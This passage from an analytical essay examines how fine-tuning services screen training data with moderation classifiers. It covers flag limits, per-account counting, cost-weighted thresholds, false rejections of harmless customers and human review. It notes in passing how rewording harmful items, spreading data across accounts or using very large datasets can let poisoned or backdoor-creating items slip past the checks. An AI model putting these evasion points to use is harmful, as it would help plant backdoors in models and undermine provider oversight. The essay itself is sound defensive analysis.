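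The number of attempts is weak evidence of intent, because honest developers who don't know which lines caused a refusal also keep trying. An automatic count of attempts by the customers on OpenAI's forum who removed flagged items and resubmitted would have looked much like a count for someone probing the classifier. The changes between attempts are better evidence. A customer who deletes whole sections from a dubious source is probably cleaning the data, while one who changes only the wording and keeps the harmful meaning probably isn't, though a person would have to read the changes to be sure.

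### Counting by account

OpenAI already counts violations over time when customers use its models. According to its documentation on safety checks, OpenAI has sorted requests by risk since it introduced GPT-5. If an organisation repeatedly makes high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. These measures currently cover suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's fine-tuning guide describes checks on each job but no similar total across jobs.

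Losing an account deters abuse much better than losing a dataset does. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple condition for this. Let G be what someone gains from an undetected violation and L what they lose if the inspector catches them. Ignoring false alarms, breaking the rules doesn't pay if the probability of escaping detection is below

L / (L + G).

A hostile customer loses very little when a dataset is refused. If L, the loss from being caught, is a hundredth of G, the gain from success, the service has to catch about 99 percent of attempts before they stop being worthwhile. If the customer would lose their account, and that loss is as large as the gain, catching just over half is enough. In a version of the model with false alarms, penalties for innocent behaviour weaken this effect, because a customer who may be punished anyway has less reason to obey.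 Avenhaus also found that an inspector who credibly announces the inspection rule in advance can get the other side to comply fully, where it would otherwise commit some violations. OpenAI announces the warning period for model requests but keeps the flag limit for training files secret.

These calculations assume the customer weighs gains against losses. They don't apply to a shop that doesn't know its forum posts are harmful, so a clear warning would work better there than a threat.

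An account limit is much less effective if the same person can open another account. The new account costs little, so L is small again, and the service counts each account's flags separately. If the ten datasets in the example came from ten unconnected accounts, each account would show only one unremarkable count. A service can look for links such as a shared payment method or company registration, but any of these links can also connect innocent people. OpenAI asks businesses that build on its models to stop their own blocked users from opening new accounts, which suggests that it can't reliably do so itself.

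Shared accounts create the opposite problem. A university or software company may train models for hundreds of people under one organisation, and one careless team could exhaust the limit for everyone. For model requests, OpenAI lets businesses attach a *safety identifier*, a stable code for each end user, so that it can block one person without blocking the rest. The identifiers are optional and don't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, and OpenAI says it currently can't unblock a blocked identifier. A fine-tuning service could ask for a similar code for each team or client that supplies data, which would also come closer to ISO's requirement to treat each producer separately.

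Customers whose data covers sensitive subjects are harder to accommodate, because pooling datasets magnifies the effect of small errors in the assumed false-flag rate. A harmless customer whose true rate is 0.95 percent would draw 95 flags in ten datasets, as many as the customer with 50 harmful items. Over 100 datasets, even a rate of 0.6 percent instead of 0.5 would produce about 600 flags where the service expected 500, an excess of 4.5 standard deviations. A customer's vocabulary can easily cause an excess that is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

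For model requests, OpenAI offers a special access programme for beneficial work in the life sciences. A fine-tuning service could similarly have someone read a sample of a new customer's flagged items, estimate the customer's normal false-flag rate, and count only flags above that rate. If nobody read the sample, any harmful items in the customer's early datasets would be counted as part of the normal rate. An excess of flags across ten datasets is therefore a good reason to have someone read the flagged items, but a poor reason to close the account automatically.

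## What false rejections cost and where to set the threshold

When a provider rejects a harmless dataset, the customer doesn't get the fine-tuned model, spends hours hunting for items to remove, and sometimes loses the project. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft publishes how often this happens. The public evidence is mostly complaints, which describe the harm to individual customers but don't show how many have been affected.

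### What refused customers report

After OpenAI's support staff suggested another attempt, the academic who was training a model on political discourse tried SemEval 2018, a public benchmark of Twitter posts for detecting a writer's stance. OpenAI refused it too, according to the academic's posts in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*. Another customer in the thread was working with election campaign emails. One customer failed again after removing 17 of 900 items. Another had no obvious items to remove, because the Moderation API gave none of their data a score above 0.12 in any category. Some customers got small subsets through when the full file failed. This could mean that OpenAI limits the number of flags, or that the part they left out contained a few bad items.

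Image customers have only slightly better numbers. The customer in wguo6358's thread who lost about 100 of 22,000 images pointed out that OpenAI's log didn't distinguish policy violations from failed downloads, so some of the 100 may have been network errors. In *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning*, a customer whose images were almost all plant photographs reported that OpenAI had skipped 1,730 of 9,443 examples, or 18 percent. The message listed children, faces and people as reasons, alongside inaccessible links and invalid formats, but gave no count for each, so moderation may have caused nearly all of those skips or hardly any.

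The customer who wanted $500 back had trained a model on a small special-purpose programming language, and OpenAI refused the result for "harassment". The customer had also spent a week on attempts that stalled at file validation. *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* mentions several earlier refusals, which the customer had not reported because those jobs cost about $5. False rejections of such inexpensive jobs probably often go unreported.

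None of this shows how often false rejections happen, because customers whose jobs succeed rarely post about it, and someone with a harmful dataset has a reason to call it harmless. Honest customers can also be wrong, as wguo6358 was about the photographs with faces in them.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI blocked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after they were trained only on BookCorpus, a fairly innocuous collection of books. But OpenAI allowed a job in which 0.5 percent of the examples were deliberately biased news and the rest were BookCorpus. The researchers couldn't explain this. They guessed that OpenAI avoids a stricter limit on training data because it would reject too many harmless files.

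### Error rates by subject, dialect and group

Published tests give false-positive rates for public moderation classifiers, but not for the private checks on training data. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The table shows how often two of the services flagged texts that human annotators had labelled harmless.

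| Test collection | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (machine-written, mostly without slurs) | 5.6% | 16.4% |
| SBIC (stereotypes and implied insults) | 9.0% | 32.0% |
| Civil Comments (longer online comments) | 17.1% | 20.4% |
| HateXplain (short posts, often with explicit language) | 41.1% | 61.2% |

These rates are far above the 0.5 percent in the base example because half of each collection is hate speech and the harmless half covers similar subjects. Help-desk questions would draw far fewer flags. The tests date from 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced the model. Still, the false-flag rate for one classifier varied sevenfold, so a single rate means little unless you know what the text is about.

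Newer classifiers also flag harmless text that contains alarming words. The guardrail in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) flags 4.8 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test built from phrases such as "killing a computer process". At that rate, a dataset of 1,000 items would get 48 flags. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three guardrails on the same 257,210 sentences, and they flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. A customer's dataset could therefore get 15 flags per thousand items from one provider and 42 from another.

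Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, found that one of four current language models wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the non-hateful statements about Black people in a standard test, against at most 3.6 percent for any other group. The gap shrank when they compared sentences identical except for the group. Eight of the model's 13 false flags on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. The test includes such slurs for only some groups. Another of the four models wrongly flagged 27 of 173 texts that quote hate speech in order to challenge it.

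A test of reclaimed slurs produced much worse results. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 social media posts that members of the affected communities had labelled. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its makers designed it for chatbot requests rather than standalone posts. All the systems agreed least with human judgment on language reclaimed within Black communities.

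*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Human annotators were part of the cause, since they used that label less often when they knew a tweet's likely dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports a similar problem in a popular emotion classifier, whose false positive rate for anger was 25 percent on general American English and 60 percent on African American English. Emotion detection is a different task from moderation, but a classifier that mistakes a dialect for anger could easily mistake it for harassment too.

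Some flags reported as false are arguably correct. *GLiGuard* (2026) reviewed its classifier's errors and found that the classifier over-flagged educational discussion of sensitive subjects, but that it had good reason to flag a notable share of the prompts counted as errors. Its actual false-flag rate is probably lower than its benchmark score implies.

### Customers who need the flagged items

Batch rejection with one limit for everybody hurts people who study, moderate or answer harmful speech the most. Suppose a charity trains a model to reply to online hate, and each of its 1,000 items quotes a hateful post before challenging it. At the rate of 27 in 173, the dataset would draw about 156 flags, so it would exceed a limit of 10 or even 100 every time.

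Filtering would let the charity train a model, but without the 156 flagged items. These were the hardest for the classifier to distinguish from real hate, and they probably contain the most explicit quotations. The model would therefore be trained on few examples of the posts that most need an answer.

A company building its own moderation classifier has a similar problem. If 500 of its items are harmless posts like those in HateXplain, a filter with the same false-positive rate as the OpenAI model in the 2024 test would remove about 205 of them. Without those crude jokes, quotations and reclaimed slurs as examples of what not to flag, the new classifier may well repeat the provider's mistakes.

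### Weighing the two costs

A service can't avoid both kinds of error, but it can compare what they cost. Let q be the probability that a dataset is harmful, given its flags and whatever else the service knows. Let C_R be the cost of a false rejection and C_A the cost of a false acceptance. If correct decisions cost nothing, refusing the dataset has an expected cost of (1 − q)C_R and accepting it has an expected cost of qC_A. Refusing is cheaper when

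qC_A > (1 − q)C_R,

which rearranges to

q > C_R / (C_R + C_A).

This applies the general rule from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost.

If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the service should refuse any dataset that is more than 10 percent likely to be harmful. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. In the earlier example where one dataset in 100 contained 20 harmful items, the probability of harm was 0.4 percent at 14 flags, 5.1 percent at 15 and 39 percent at 16. A service with the 10 percent threshold should therefore refuse datasets with 16 or more flags, and one with the 1 percent threshold should refuse those with 15 or more, so treating false acceptances as 11 times worse lowers the limit by only one flag.

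Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the best decision depends only on the ratio of one class's prior probability times its cost to the other's. Doubling the odds that a submitted dataset is harmful changes the limit as much as doubling C_A, so a service that is unsure of both needs only a rough estimate of their product.

By this standard, refusing datasets with more than ten flags is much too strict for that example. Out of a million submissions, it would turn away about 13,400 harmless datasets. A limit of 15 would turn away about 65 harmless datasets and accept about 10 of the 10,000 harmful ones. At a nine-to-one cost ratio, the total cost would fall from 13,400 times C_R to about 155 times C_R. But the looser limit would also accept about 75 percent of datasets with ten harmful items, up from 6.5 percent, which the example doesn't account for.

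Most of the customers a service refuses may be innocent, even if it rarely refuses an innocent customer. *Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* (2024) gives the example of a plan that rejects 5 percent of good lots and 75 percent of bad ones. If 20 percent of lots are bad, 21.1 percent of the rejected lots are good, but if only 4 percent are bad, 61.5 percent of the rejected lots are good. In the fine-tuning example, with a limit of ten flags, about 57 percent of refused datasets would be harmless.

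These costs are hard to measure, but a service can also use the rule in reverse to work out how much damage its threshold assumes. If a false rejection costs a customer $500 in lost work, a service that refuses datasets once the probability of harm reaches 1 percent is acting as if a harmful dataset would do $49,500 of damage. That figure may be far too low for a dataset that teaches a model to help with biological weapons, and far too high for one that only teaches it to swear.

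The service decides whether to reject a dataset, but the customer bears most of C_R. Because the service shares the blame for C_A, it will refuse too many datasets if it counts only its own losses.

How a service weighs the two errors matters more when some customers work on sensitive subjects. When another 1 in 100 datasets was harmless but covered a sensitive subject, with 2 percent of its items falsely flagged, a dataset with 20 flags was 49 percent likely to be harmful. A service that considers the two errors equally bad should accept that dataset, but one that considers accepting a harmful dataset nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one should refuse it. The stricter service would accept at most 16 flags and so refuse about 78 percent of the harmless customers who work on the sensitive subject. Given how it weighs the errors, this limit does less harm on average, but the false rejections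 fall on the same group of customers each time.

### How the limit depends on the size of the dataset

A harmless dataset of 100,000 items gets 500 flags on average at the base false-flag rate, with a standard deviation of 22. With a limit of ten flags, it would always be rejected. Fifty harmful items add only about 45 flags, or two standard deviations, which is easy to mistake for random variation.

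To refuse the same small share of harmless datasets at every size, the limit has to be the expected number of false flags plus a margin:

c = fN + z√(Nf(1 − f)),

where z is about 2.2 for a false-rejection rate near 1.4 percent. The last column of the table shows how many harmful items a dataset must contain before this limit has a 90 percent chance of catching it.

| Items | Average false flags | Standard deviation | Limit | Harmful items needed for a 90% chance of refusal |
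|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 7.1 | 66 | about 29 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 22.3 | 549 | about 88 |

The number needed grows with the square root of the dataset's size. For a backdoor, this count matters more than the share of the data, so the test gets worse as datasets grow, even though the share needed falls from 1 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

A percentage limit is simpler but can let many more harmful items through. If the service rejects datasets with more than 1 percent of items flagged, a dataset of 100,000 items can have up to 1,000 flags. A dataset that size with 500 harmful items would get about 950 flags and pass 99 percent of the time.

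For large datasets, lowering the false-flag rate helps more than any change to the limit. Suppose the service runs a slower, more careful check on the 500 flagged items that removes nine out of ten false flags but keeps the correct ones. A harmless dataset would then have about 50 flags left, with a standard deviation of 7, and the 45 flags from harmful items would raise the count by more than six standard deviations.

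### The score cutoff and the limit on flags

Most moderation classifiers score each item and flag it if the score exceeds a cutoff, which is separate from the acceptance number c. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) inferred from more than a million artificial sentences that OpenAI's public classifier flags hate speech at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.629. The refused customer whose highest score was 0.12 was well below the cutoff inferred for OpenAI's public classifier, so the private check either scores text differently or uses a much lower cutoff.

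Raising c reduces false rejections and increases false acceptances. Raising the score cutoff while c stays the same has the same effects, because the classifier then flags fewer items, both harmful and harmless. The table shows what happens when the service changes c and the cutoff together. It assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless items follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the middle cutoff gives the rates in the base example. Each dataset has 1,000 items.

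| Cutoff | Catch rate | False-flag rate | Limit (c) | Harmless datasets refused | Datasets with 10 harmful items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 93.7% | 1% | 10 | 42% | 0.1% |
| Low | 93.7% | 1% | 17 | 1.4% | 30% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.5% | 10 | 1.4% | 6.5% |
| High | 77.8% | 0.1% | 10 | practically none | 86% |
| High | 77.8% | 0.1% | 4 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

With the high cutoff and a limit of four, both errors are smaller than in the base example, even though the classifier misses more than twice as many harmful items. Harmful items are rare, so false flags are the main source of noise in the count, and a high cutoff removes most of these false flags. The high cutoff is a poor choice for filtering because 22 percent of harmful items would reach training instead of 10 percent.

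A service that both counts and filters flagged items could therefore use two cutoffs, counting only items above the higher one towards the limit and removing every item above the lower one. The benefit depends on how the real scores are distributed, which a service can measure on its own labelled data.

Existing thresholds don't seem well chosen. Hartmann and colleagues report that OpenAI's model, tested on the SBIC dataset, scored a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one 81 percent of the time, but classified only 67 percent of texts correctly. They suspect that the thresholds cause some of the errors and want providers to give better advice on setting them.

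However, changing the cutoff can't fix a classifier that gives harmful and harmless text similar scores. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on a representative day of Twitter posts, of which 0.29 percent were hateful. No cutoff caught most of the hateful posts without flagging a large amount of harmless text. Even among tweets with the top 0.5 percent of scores, 38 percent were offensive but not hateful.

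Rewriting the classifier's instructions may do no more than moving the cutoff would. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed slurs were allowed, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It made fewer mistakes on reclaimed language, but they conclude that it had become more lenient without getting better at telling the two uses apart.

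### The three rules compared

The next table shows the average number of harmful items that reach training when a dataset contains 50 of them. The limits are 10 flags for the small dataset and 549 for the large one, so the service refuses about 1.4 percent of harmless datasets of either size. A catch rate of 30 percent represents harmful items that the classifier often misses.

| Dataset | Catch rate | Pure rejection | Pure filtering | Filter-then-reject |
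|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 90% | practically 0 | 5 | practically 0 |
| 1,000 items | 30% | 0.3 | 35 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 items | 90% | 29 | 5 | 3 |
| 100,000 items | 30% | 47 | 35 | 33 |

In the small dataset, rejection works well even with the weak classifier. The 15 harmful items it catches bring the total to about 20 flags, enough to reject the dataset, while filtering removes those 15 but leaves the other 35 in the training data. In the large dataset, there are so many false flags that the harmful items barely change the total, and filtering does better at both catch rates, though no rule helps much there with the weak classifier.

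Pure filtering turns no customers away, but it removes about 5 harmless items from every small dataset and about 500 from every large one, which is a trivial loss for most customers. Filter-then-reject removes the same items and also turns away the 1.4 percent.

If a large dataset had 500 harmful items instead of 50, a filter alone could leave enough of them to create a backdoor, but at the higher catch rate the dataset would almost always be rejected under the scaled limit. A limit is therefore still worth having for large datasets.

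Riew and Bai (1984) developed a sampling plan for manufacturing that closely resembles the combined rule. It has three possible decisions: accept the lot, screen it for defects, or scrap it. Their screening, like filtering, is fallible. They set the limits between the decisions by minimising total cost, and one version of their model assumes that lots come in two qualities, like the harmless and harmful datasets in the example above.

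Filtering also raises the threshold for refusal, because a falsely accepted dataset does less damage once most of its harmful items are gone. If filtering reduces C_A from 99 to 9.9 times C_R, the threshold rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. This justifies refusing fewer customers only if the service filters well and its classifier catches the kind of harm the service is most worried about.

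### Limits by type of harm

A single limit for all flags treats a rude word and instructions for a bomb as equally bad. The cost rule suggests separate limits, because C_A differs enormously between harms and the classifier's accuracy also varies. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the public classifier's precision-recall curve for each category. This measures how well the classifier finds harmful items without false flags, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier scores 0.950 for sexual content, 0.790 for hate, 0.747 for advice on illicit acts and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These scores also depend on how common each harm was in the test data, so they allow only a rough comparison.

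The most serious categories may justify acting on a single flag. Suppose one dataset in 10,000 contains an item of sexual content about a child, and the classifier catches such an item 90 percent of the time but wrongly flags one harmless item in 100,000. A dataset of 1,000 items with one such flag is still less than 1 percent likely to contain sexual content about a child. If C_A is a thousand times C_R, refusing the dataset is still better than accepting it. It is better still to pause the job and have a trained reviewer look at the flagged item before accusing anybody.

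With crude language, a false acceptance may do no more harm than a false rejection, so the service could set a high limit or only filter the flagged items. It could also ask the customer whether the language is part of the task.

Separate limits for each category create more chances to refuse a harmless customer. If a service had 13 categories, each with a 1.4 percent false-rejection rate and independent errors, it would refuse about 16 percent of harmless datasets. To keep the total near 1.4 percent, each category's rate would have to be about 0.1 percent.

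Accuracy can also differ between target groups within one category. Wang and Song found that one model missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups. A single threshold for hate would protect women less than other groups, and lowering it would mean refusing more people who write about hate.

### Human review and appeals

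A human reviewer is worth paying for when the flags leave real doubt. If a review costs C_H and reliably gives the right answer, it is cheaper than accepting when qC_A > C_H and cheaper than refusing when (1 − q)C_R > C_H. The service should therefore review a dataset when

C_H / C_A < q < 1 − C_H / C_R.

Suppose a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, and a review is a twentieth as bad as a false rejection. The band then runs from 0.6 to 95 percent. In the example with one harmful dataset in 100 and a constant false-flag rate, this means reviewing datasets with 15, 16 or 17 flags, accepting those with fewer and rejecting those with more. Only about one dataset in 3,000 falls in the band.

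Including the one dataset in 100 that is harmless but covers a sensitive subject raises the workload to about 19 reviews per 1,000 submissions, and nearly half of the reviewed datasets are harmless. Almost every dataset with 15 or more flags now needs review, but these are still less than 2 percent of submissions.

Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers are far better at ranking tweets by how likely they are to be hateful than at labeling them as hateful or not, with about half of hateful tweets in the top 3.2 percent of scores. A reviewer can therefore find out most quickly whether a dataset contains anything harmful by starting with the highest-scoring items. To estimate what share of the flags are correct, the reviewer needs a random sample of flagged items, because the top-scoring ones will make the dataset look worse than it is.

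The classifier's stated confidence is a less dependable guide. Two of the models Wang and Song tested were usually less confident when they were wrong, but another reported a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84 percent of its errors. If a service sent only low-confidence verdicts to a human, most of that model's mistakes would go unreviewed. Reviewers can also be wrong. In the Twitter study, trained annotators agreed only moderately on borderline cases.

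An appeal gives the reviewer information that the file doesn't contain, such as what the model is for and why the data includes abusive language. A second classifier would often repeat the first one's mistake. Wang and Song's four models all failed on the same 26 test items, whereas independent errors would have produced about 2.7 shared failures. Most of the 26 items were abuse of individuals, which the models counted as hate speech but the test's definition didn't.

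A quick appeal also lowers C_R, the cost of a false rejection. If it cut C_R to a fifth of its original value, the threshold for an initial cost ratio of nine to one would fall from 10 percent to about 2 percent, so the service could justify a stricter first check. This works only if someone answers the appeals, and customers in the political-data thread had waited weeks without a reply.

Appeal outcomes don't show the overall rate of false rejections, because many customers give up or go elsewhere instead of appealing. A service could measure that rate by having people review a random sample of all refused datasets. Publishing the result would give customers their first real figure for how often the service refuses harmless datasets.
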